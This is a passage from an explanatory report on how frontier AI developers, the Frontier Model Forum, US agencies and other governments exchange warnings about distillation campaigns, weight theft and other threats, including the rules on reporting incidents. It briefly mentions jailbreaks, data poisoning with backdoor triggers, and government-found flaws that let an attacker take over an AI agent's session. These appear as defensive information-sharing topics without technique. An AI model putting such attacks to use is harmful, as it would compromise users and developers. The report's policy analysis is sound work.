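Now suppose the developer also checks the flagged accounts for a suspicious pattern in their prompts. This check has the same success and error rates as the address list, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the list's mistakes. It confirms 80 percent of the 800 abusive accounts, or 640, and 0.5 percent of the 4,995 honest ones, or about 25:

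640 ÷ (640 + 25) ≈ 0.96, or 96 percent

The address list flags 80 percent of abusive accounts and 0.5 percent of honest ones, so a match multiplies the odds that an account is abusive by 160. Those odds are 1 to 999 before any check, about 1 to 6 after a match on the address list, and about 26 to 1 if the prompts match as well.

With the extra check, the developer misses 360 abusive accounts instead of 200, but avoids wrongly closing about 4,970 honest ones. The extra check also makes human review practical. At ten minutes per account, one person would need about 24 working weeks to review every account on the address list, but less than three to review the accounts that fail both checks.

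### Blocking accounts on a rival's word

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a developer should normally treat a rival's warning as a reason to investigate an account rather than close it. The developer can check the account against its own records, ask the customer to prove who they are, or slow the account down while somebody checks. A wrongly suspected customer can recover from any of these more easily than from losing a service they have built a product on.

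The strength of a match as evidence also depends on which accounts the recipient checks. Suppose it applies the same address list only to 10,000 accounts that came through one suspicious reseller, and that all 1,000 abusive accounts are among them. The list again flags 800 abusive accounts but only 45 honest ones, so about 95 percent of the flagged accounts are abusive. The recipient could much more easily justify closing accounts on that evidence alone.

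For the same reason, a sender can't promise that its indicator is "95 percent accurate" for everyone. The sender may have measured that figure among customers with a high rate of abuse, and a recipient with few abusive customers would get far worse results. A warning would be more useful if it included the share of abusive accounts the indicator catches and the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. The recipient could then combine those rates with an estimate of how common abuse is on its own service.

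The jump from 14 to 96 percent also depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, and often their mistakes will be related. For example, honest researchers in a region where the developer's service is hard to reach may use the same commercial proxies as distillers. If they also ask the model to grade answers and explain each grade, both checks would flag them. If half of the 4,995 honest accounts on the address list also triggered the prompt check, there would be about 2,500 false alarms alongside the 640 true ones, and only 20 percent of the flags would be correct.

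In the worst case, both indicators come from the same observation. A developer might tell a rival about an address, and the rival might find a match and mention the address to a government agency. If the agency then puts it in an advisory, a third company could count three sources for a single observation. That company would be back at 14 percent while believing it had much stronger evidence. So the sender of a warning should explain how it got the information and whether the information came from somebody else.

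Old indicators make this worse. If the distiller had replaced half of its addresses since the rival made the list, the list would catch about 400 abusive accounts and still flag 4,995 honest ones. Only 7 percent of the flagged accounts would be abusive.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

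Companies had already exchanged some information by then. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models. The Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to learn about them. The agreement also lets members share material they would not publish, and it covers three categories of information.

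| Category | Examples given by the Forum | What a member might report |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | The trigger of a backdoor found in a public data set |
| Threats | Potential threat actors, ways of attacking, cyber-threat indicators | Accounts and prompts that seem to belong to a distillation campaign |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, models acting autonomously | A new model's ability to break into networks without help |

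The "capabilities of concern" category mostly covers what a company's own model can do, rather than who is attacking it. The "threats" category covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. That clearly includes stealing a working copy of the weights, but it might not include an employee taking chip designs, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or someone hiding a recorder in a conference room.

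The Forum's channel covers only dangers unique to frontier AI, which creates a similar problem for software attacks. The malicious LiteLLM and TanStack packages of 2026 reached AI companies, but they also infected thousands of other businesses. The Forum expects its members to use other channels for ordinary threats like these. That keeps its own channel focused, but many of the best-documented attacks on AI companies are outside its scope or borderline.

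The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. They include detecting threats, testing models, fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems and planning for incidents. A member may therefore use a rival's report of a jailbreak to repair its own model, but not to persuade the rival's customers to switch.

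The Traffic Light Protocol's labels control who may see a warning, but not what they may do with it. Competitors need both kinds of limit, because a company's sales department could use a rival's warning without sharing it outside the company.

The brief also separates sharing information from reporting incidents and responding to them. If a developer found poisoned training examples from a contractor, it could share the batch numbers with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, report the incident to an authority if a law required it, and respond by removing the examples and retraining the model. The Forum deals mainly with sharing. It wrote in slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

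### Sharing information about distillation

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes this as an announcement by the companies and adds that they planned to report Chinese attempts publicly. But the Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, contains no such announcement.

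The companies had probably exchanged some information before April, since Anthropic knew in February that other firms had seen some of the same distillers. In its post on the campaigns that month, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers. The Forum published its brief on distillation the same day.

Shared warnings can help because, according to the agencies' advisory, distillers try to copy the best features of each developer's models. A developer that recognises the wording of a training prompt could share it with a rival, which might find the same wording in prompts from different accounts. A match would be stronger evidence than a shared address, and the wording would still be useful after the operators replaced every account.

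Sharing the exact wording of an attacker's prompts would help catch only a careless operator. When the prompts arrive in thousands of variations, other firms need to know what they have in common, such as an unusual instruction about how to format the reasoning or a rare spelling mistake. An analyst has to spend time finding that shared feature and checking that honest customers' prompts don't contain it.

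The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* compares the arrangement to the cybersecurity industry, where companies routinely share data on attacks. The comparison is fair for addresses and false accounts, but prompts are more sensitive because a customer wrote them and they may reveal what a rival's model does especially well.

The Decoder also cites a US government estimate, reported by Bloomberg, that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. If the companies want to protect that revenue, they may not be using the information for safety or security alone, as the agreement requires. The Forum answers that a distilled model can copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards. That is a better argument for sharing information about someone extracting hacking skills than about someone copying a customer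 service style.

Antitrust law also limits what the companies, as competitors, may tell each other. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, asked Congress for clearer guidance on this and said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

### Who is outside the Forum?

The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026. xAI is the most obvious absence, because the agencies' advisory lists its Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled. xAI may get warnings from individual companies or the government, but the agreement gives it no right to the members' warnings. A distiller that the six members had blocked could concentrate on xAI, which might have to discover the same accounts and prompts itself.

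The French developer Mistral and all the Chinese developers are also outside the Frontier Model Forum. The smaller companies that hold valuable parts of the training pipeline are outside it too. The forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Mercor, for example, supplies training data to frontier developers but does not develop such models itself. Many maintainers of free software packages don't have a company that could apply.

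The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working to include them. More members would let the group see more attacks, but each new member also adds staff who could leak a warning and a competitor who could misuse it.

### What has the Forum achieved?

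The February update reports that members had "successfully shared" information in the three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used this information to prepare guidance and test data on prompts about biology or hacking that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The May brief calls the first year's results "promising" and says that the exchanges led to concrete improvements at member companies.

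It gives no figures for any of this, so outsiders don't know how many warnings the members sent, whether all six contributed, how quickly the warnings arrived or whether any stopped an attack. The only public judgement of the programme comes from the organisation that runs it, though that judgement may be right. There are good reasons to keep the warnings secret, but the Forum could publish totals without helping an attacker. The most informative would be how often a recipient found a match on its own systems, and how many of the matched accounts turned out to belong to legitimate users.

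A low number of warnings wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign. Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI should "focus on signal rather than volume", and the May brief warns that information without context or clear relevance burdens the people who receive it. For example, a developer with 999,000 honest accounts might use 20 unrelated indicators that each wrongly flag 0.5 percent of them. If it investigated every account that matched at least one indicator, it would investigate about 95,000 honest accounts.

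Members that are so selective may withhold something useful because it looks trivial. A single odd account means little to the company that sees it, but it could be important to a rival that has seen 50 like it. The brief recommends voluntary sharing of near misses and early warning signs that don't justify a formal report to the government. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether members do this.

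### How the Forum differs from an ISAC

An ISAC serves a whole sector, including many organisations with small security teams, and much of its work is passing on and explaining warnings from elsewhere. The Forum connects six large companies that have expert security teams, and any of them may be the first to see a new attack.

For example, two days after the agencies published their distillation advisory, WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, sent its members a summary, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). A WaterISAC analyst explained that the recommended defences were for AI developers and lay outside the water sector's usual concerns, but suggested that utilities ask their AI suppliers how they detect account abuse and data extraction.

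A utility with one part-time security worker probably wouldn't have read the original. OpenAI already understands distillation, but it needs to know what Anthropic saw last night. An ISAC also covers common threats to its sector, such as hacked routers, while the Forum covers only threats specific to frontier AI.

Meserole said that the Forum's channel complements the ISACs. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because trusted relationships take time to build. His reasoning is sensible, but he runs one of the existing channels and so has an interest in that advice. The US government has proposed an ISAC for AI, which could reach the hosting companies, contractors and smaller developers that the Forum leaves out.

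### What cloud providers and resellers can see

Even if every developer joined the Forum, they would see only part of a distillation campaign. Many requests reach a model through another company, which may know more about the customer than the developer does.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the company in between can see |
|---|---|---|
| Directly through the developer's API | The account, payment details, network address and prompts | Nothing, because there is no such company |
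| Through a cloud provider | Often very little about the customer or the prompts | The customer's account, payment details and network address |
| Through a routing service | The prompts, arriving under the service's own credentials | The customer's account, and the same customer's requests to rival models |
| Through a "transfer station" | The prompts, arriving from false or shared accounts | The buyer's payment and network address |

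Suppose a campaign sends 90,000 requests a day about one narrow skill and splits them equally between a developer, a cloud provider and a routing service. If each company investigates only customers who send more than 50,000 such requests a day, none will investigate the 30,000 it receives. If they combined their records, they would see the whole campaign.

NSA, CISA and the FBI therefore want developers, cloud platforms and routing services to compare what they see. The NSA also said infrastructure companies could help coordinate the defence, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But as SecureWorld pointed out, the agencies didn't say who should bring these companies together or what legal protection they would have.

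The Forum could do part of this, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large cloud providers as well as members. But its published rules don't mention the members' cloud businesses, which have their own obligations to customers. Amazon, for example, promises to keep customers' inputs from the developers. Independent routing services such as OpenRouter are not members.

To combine their records of a campaign, the companies also need a way to identify the same customer in each set. Many routing services remove identifying data automatically, so the prompts may be the only thing left to compare, and a cloud provider may have promised not to share them. The developer could instead send the cloud provider a description of the suspicious prompts. The provider could then search its own traffic, where its contracts allow that, and deal with the account itself. This would keep customers' text with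 the provider, but the provider would have to be willing to lose a paying customer.

Transfer stations can also see the buyers, but their business depends on hiding those buyers, so a developer can't expect the stations to cooperate. The developer could instead buy access from one as an ordinary customer, watch which accounts its own requests arrive from, and warn other developers about the pattern.

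None of this helps if the copier never sends the model a request. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can also buy conversations other people have already had with a model, which is much harder to stop. The prompts would come from real customers with ordinary purposes, whose accounts showed no suspicious activity. A developer might learn of the sale from an advertisement or an informant, but there would be no distiller's account to flag.

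## How do AI firms and governments exchange warnings?

A US developer that discovers an attack can report it to at least four federal agencies, but it usually doesn't have to. The agencies have published more about what they want from companies than about what they give companies in return. Some governments have begun to require reports, though they differ on which incidents companies must report. Under California law, a developer must report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must report a theft of weights within five days.

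| US agency | What a developer might send | What it might get back |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Traces of an attack, hostile prompts, details of the affected systems | Warnings based on several victims' reports |
| FBI | Evidence of a crime | An investigation, or news that it is the victim of an attack it hadn't noticed |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | Early access to a model, research findings | Flaws that government testers found |
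| NSA | Signs of foreign spying, findings that affect national security | Threat intelligence and help with security |

### Reporting an attack to CISA

CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which companies and government agencies share information and plan responses to attacks. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how AI companies can take part, and everything in it is voluntary.

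A developer that finds someone has used a stolen login to reach a server holding model weights can email the collaborative or fill in an encrypted web form. CISA's checklist covers how the developer noticed the intrusion, the network addresses and file fingerprints involved, the dates, the affected model and software, what the intruder took, who the attacker might be, and how confident the developer is about the attacker's identity. CISA accepts incomplete reports.

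CISA also asks whether the company saw the activity itself or heard about it from another organisation, and whether anyone has already reported it. The answers help CISA avoid counting the same observation several times after companies have passed it on to each other.

CISA then combines the report with others, checks it, anonymises it and adds what it already knows. It can notify other victims, share ways to detect the attack, publish an advisory or coordinate action against the attacker's servers. A developer could benefit from this even if it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, because CISA may have received a similar report from a bank or a water company.

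Some of the questions are specific to AI. A company can include the hostile prompt and the model's response, describe the training data, and say whether it fixed the problem by going back to an earlier version of the model. These details would suit a report of data poisoning. The playbook is less suited to reporting distillation, because it covers only cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities.

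The collaborative prepared the playbook partly through exercises, including one at Scale AI in San Francisco that simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. Officials and executives told Axios that building enough trust to share confidential information had taken three and a half years. Eric Wenger of the network equipment company Cisco said the exercises let companies meet the officials and see that they would use the information as expected.

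That trust depends partly on particular people staying in their jobs. CISA published the playbook six days before the second Trump administration took office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by February 2026 the agency was trying to refill its "depleted ranks". CISA doesn't appear to have published how many AI incidents companies have reported through the collaborative, or how quickly it passed on warnings.

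### The FBI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A company can report a suspected crime to its local FBI office or through the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. With a warrant, the FBI can seize an attacker's server. Investigators sometimes find traces of other victims on it and notify those victims. But a company that reports a theft may hear little for months, because the FBI keeps evidence confidential while it builds a case.

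OpenAI's executives decided not to tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion because they believed no foreign government was involved. They may have been right, but they relied only on their own evidence, which the FBI could have compared with other cases. When reporting is voluntary, a company often has to guess who attacked it before deciding whether to ask the investigators best placed to identify the attacker.

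CAISI mostly deals with flaws in models and products. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under voluntary agreements, developers give it access to their models, sometimes before release, and it tells them what its testers find.

OpenAI described one such exchange in September 2025. CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is one of the few government warnings to an AI developer for which both the contents and the developer's response are public. However, it concerned flaws that an attacker might exploit rather than an attack under way.

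### The NSA and research on breaking codes

The NSA spies on foreign communications and also protects US government systems. Its AI Security Center, created in 2023, works with companies. In December 2026, two news stories described exchanges between the agency and AI developers that are rarely made public.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

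The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to VandeHei, the companies' private reports also led the NSA to warn the public sooner than they had expected and to publish guidance on switching to the newer standards.

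The NSA replied on 8 December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against them (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It also said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett 2026) described this as pushing back on the reports of a pause. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on encryption.

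Both accounts could be accurate. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration, which includes many agencies besides the NSA, and a pause in one line of research wouldn't necessarily slow AI as a whole. The report is plausible, but nobody has published the request, VandeHei doesn't name his sources, and the NSA has neither confirmed nor clearly denied the report.

A request like this is easier to understand because such a secret can be so small. Limits on outgoing data can delay the theft of a 2-terabyte model for months, but a description of a new mathematical method might fit in a few pages. A spy could photograph it or memorise the main idea. If the developer never does the work, there is nothing to steal. However, researchers in another country may find the same weakness anyway, and defenders would then know less about it. The NSA also wants ways to break codes for its own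 use, so it isn't a neutral judge of who should do the research.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that reports a worrying discovery may therefore get help, but it may also lose a product launch, which gives it a reason to report less or to report later.

### The AI-ISAC is still a plan

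All these channels connect one company to one agency at a time. To spread warnings more widely, the White House ordered an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would be the first ISAC for a particular technology, since existing ones serve sectors such as water or finance.

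A developer could tell the AI-ISAC about a malicious software package or a new way to manipulate a model, and the center could alert hospitals and power companies that use the same software.

Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave an update on the planned AI information-sharing center on 3 February 2026. The plan was then a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry. Andersen said they didn't want to duplicate what companies already had, and wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later build a parallel group.

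Nearly a year and a half after the order, neither CISA nor the White House appears to have announced the launch of an AI-ISAC. The Frontier Model Forum took about a year to negotiate its agreement among six companies that already knew each other. An AI-ISAC would have many more members with less in common, so a slow start isn't surprising. But in 2026 criminals attacked smaller companies that an AI-ISAC could have helped, such as Fireworks and Mercor.

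A related proposal would make AI a "critical infrastructure" sector, a status that energy, water and 14 other sectors already have. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that recommended this and named CISA as the agency that should lead the protection of models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and settle which agency they should call first, which is far from clear now.

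### ANCHOR-CI, a council that meets in private

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security created the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It replaces CIPAC, a system of councils that the administration abruptly closed in March 2025. After the closure, some industries stopped discussing certain sensitive subjects with the government, according to several industry representatives who spoke to reporters, Smart Cities Dive reported.

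The department's founding notice says ANCHOR-CI will hold forums where officials and companies can review current threats, discuss possible vulnerabilities and make recommendations. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the notice and lists four types of council: those for single sectors, for problems that affect several sectors, for industries, and for regions. The industry councils are for industries that span several sectors, as AI does.

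CISA approves the members and can appoint more. According to AFCEA, an association for the defence and technology industries, the notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens such meetings to the public, but CISA must still post the agendas. The system runs for two years at a time, and the department can renew it indefinitely.

ANCHOR-CI is a poor channel for urgent warnings. According to Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), a summary of the notice, it is an advisory body that makes recommendations to the secretary of homeland security through the director of CISA. A developer that discovers an intruder needs someone it can call immediately. The council's meetings are better suited to less urgent questions, such as which threats the government should investigate or how companies and agencies would work together in a large attack.

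Companies may still hesitate to speak openly in ANCHOR-CI meetings because ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections of the older system. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly. The meetings are private, but officials who attend can still act on what a company says.

### What the White House promised in April 2026

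The White House made its most specific promise to AI developers on 23 April 2026, in NSTM-4, a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent it to the heads of federal agencies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out the four commitments the administration made in it.

| Promise in NSTM-4 | What is publicly known by early December 2026 |
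|---|---|
| Tell US AI companies about distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors | Three agencies published an advisory in September that named six Chinese companies and described their methods |
| Help companies coordinate with each other | The advisory urged developers, cloud providers and routing services to compare what they see, but did not say who should organise it |
| Develop good defensive practices with industry | The advisory recommended defences |
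| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | US diplomats protested to China, but by October the government had not put any of the companies on its export blacklist over distillation |

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, a newsletter on Lawfare, called the commitments "sadly, underwhelming" in substance because they resembled measures the US had used with little success during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren mainly objected that Kratsios had not mentioned tighter limits on chip exports, which Uren considers the most effective US tool. As evidence, Uren noted that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late after the company failed to train it on Chinese chips. Uren suggested that the White House may have avoided the subject because President Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping.

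Uren's criticism is persuasive if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from distilling US models, because those companies have too much to gain for a memorandum to deter them. But sharing information has a more modest aim. A developer given a description of a network of false accounts can look for the accounts and close them, whatever happens to chip exports. Uren partly accepts this, writing that the promised measures were reasonable and would make some difference.

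The government took four and a half months to publish the advisory. Agencies may have warned developers privately before then, and those warnings would be more useful to a security team than a public document that the distillers can also read. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes the April promise as a commitment to share intelligence with companies, but outsiders can't tell how much the government shared.

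The House bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to set up a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report distillation, according to a Just Security article. The bill doesn't require the government to send anything back, although the article presumes that it would.

### The June memorandum and the task force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a broader order on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced US AI.

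The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, making data centres more secure, and joint exercises in which one team attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses. They may also include the kind of technical support the government gives defence contractors. This list is more useful than the one in NSTM-4 because it covers spies, disloyal employees and intruders as well as distillers. But "may include" leaves the agencies free to do very little. The NSA's December statement suggests that some partnerships exist, but it doesn't identify the companies involved or what they receive.

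The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore continue exchanging warnings with it only if officials granted a waiver.

The day after the deadline, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA had no visible part in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), and still had none a month later. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

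Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. They adopted no rule. They also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fearing legal consequences.

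The administration has put its intelligence chief in charge of coordination, but the written instructions for reporting an AI incident still come from CISA. A start-up that hosts other companies' models probably doesn't have staff in Washington who know whom to call, as a large developer does.

### A fusion center, or stronger versions of what exists?

In July 2026 Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a single permanent body for exchanging warnings. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared company staff and government analysts would exchange classified and commercially sensitive information. Mythos is an Anthropic model that the government forced the company to withdraw for about two weeks in June because of the model's hacking abilities. Hersman argues that the company and the government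 were making up the rules as they went along.

Companies would send the center suspicious patterns of behaviour, dangerous prompts and the models' replies, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting them. They would not send identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The government would send back intelligence about who was seeking dangerous capabilities and how, in a form that companies could use to design safeguards. Hersman wants the center to start with biological threats because she thinks the existing channels for cyber threats are better developed.

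Hersman also proposes that nobody be allowed to use the shared information to punish a company, and that the center do no foreign spying or law enforcement of its own. Companies and government would share control of the center. It would have a small core of experts with security clearances and would produce less classified versions of its reports for everyone else.

Hersman's plan conflicts less than it seems with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to strengthen existing channels first. The Forum has no secure facilities for classified material and no authority to clear people to see it, so strengthening it can't close the gap Hersman describes. Hersman also wants the center to complement the Forum, CAISI and the ISACs, and to leave ordinary cyber threats largely to them.

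The Forum's position looks stronger for the thefts and intrusions known so far. A classified center would have added little, because most of the victims found the intruders or thieves themselves and the most useful facts about the LiteLLM attack were public. It would help more if a foreign intelligence service left no trace on the victim's network but a US agency had learned of the operation from intercepted messages.

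The proposed limits also have a drawback in cases of theft. A developer whose weights have been stolen wants the police to act quickly. Because the center would be separate from law enforcement, the developer would have to report the same facts to the FBI separately.

A fusion center would also collect many companies' secrets in one place, which would make it a target. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that hackers had got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The center's classified network would be harder to reach, but developers could reasonably ask what would happen to their information if hackers got in.

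### When must a developer report stolen weights?

If a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the finished weights of a frontier model, and nobody has been hurt, whether it must tell any government depends on where it does business.

| Rule | Must it report this theft? | To whom | Deadline | Would other developers find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, unless the theft leads to death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Only through anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
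| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently not, for the same reason | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably only through yearly reports |
| EU AI Act, for companies that signed the code of practice | Yes | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days | The code doesn't require anyone to tell them |

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them, but only when death or bodily injury results. The injury might come months after a theft, when someone uses the stolen model in an attack, and the developer would then have to connect the two. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, though they don't have to tell the state about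 a theft that has caused no death or injury.

A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any critical safety incident that puts people in imminent danger. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it has no duty to warn other developers.

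New York's legislature first passed a broader rule in June 2025. It covered theft of weights if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, but the deadline applies only to incidents the law covers.

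The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these incidents mostly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft that causes no such harm might not qualify. But the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, treats the removal of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. It gives developers five days to report one, so the deadline in the example would be 6 March. The developer must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

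Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the Act, but it can argue for its own interpretation of what counts as serious.

None of these rules clearly covers a failed attempt to steal weights. That leaves out some of the most useful warnings, because an attacker who fails at one company may try the same method at another the next day. The rules also don't cover distillation, which doesn't involve the weights, or most theft of research secrets. If Linwei Ding had copied Google's chip designs in 2026, Google would not have had to report it under any of the three rules.

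The rules also cover only model developers, not the companies that work with them, so Fireworks and Mercor had no duty under them to report the 2026 breaches. In Europe, a separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data centre companies to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, so a European host might have to report a break-in before the developer did.

A US federal rule could eventually require some AI developers to report attacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA has not finished defining who is covered. In February 2026 it announced public meetings to hear suggestions on narrowing the "scope and burden" of its draft rule, according to Mayer Brown's *CISA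 Announces Town Halls Seeking Input on CIRCIA Implementation* (2026), and in late May CISA (2026) published a revised schedule for the meetings. AI is not a separate critical infrastructure sector, but large developers could fall under the information technology sector.

China's deadlines are much shorter. Since November 2025, companies that operate networks there have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. A one-hour deadline gets the government involved quickly, but the first report can contain little more than that something has gone wrong.

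Governments use compulsory reports mainly to learn how often incidents happen and whether developers are keeping their promises. The reports are less useful as warnings because attackers can change their network addresses. A distiller or intruder who replaces 10 percent of their addresses every day would still be using only about a fifth of the reported ones fifteen days after a theft. To help others, a developer also has to send the addresses through a voluntary channel on the day it finds them.

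### Britain, and exchange among allies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, takes reports of attacks on any organisation and helps with serious ones. It also runs a free service called Early Warning, which tells organisations when the NCSC's sources show suspicious activity involving their network addresses. A company can therefore receive a warning about activity it hasn't noticed or reported.

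The AI Security Institute, like CAISI, tests models under voluntary agreements and tells developers what it finds. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. A developer in London would therefore report a stolen password to the NCSC and might hear about a new jailbreak from the institute.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's five-day rule for stolen model weights. Companies must report serious leaks of personal data within 72 hours, but model weights aren't normally treated as personal data. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require data centres to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. That would cover some of the data centres where models run, but not AI developers as such.

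Allied agencies already publish warnings together. On the same day as NSTM-4, the NCSC and agencies from several other countries issued a joint advisory about Chinese hackers who hide behind networks of other people's routers and household devices. Uren reports that the NCSC believes most hacking groups linked to China now use such networks. AI developers can use the advisory too, because hackers could attack their servers through the same networks.

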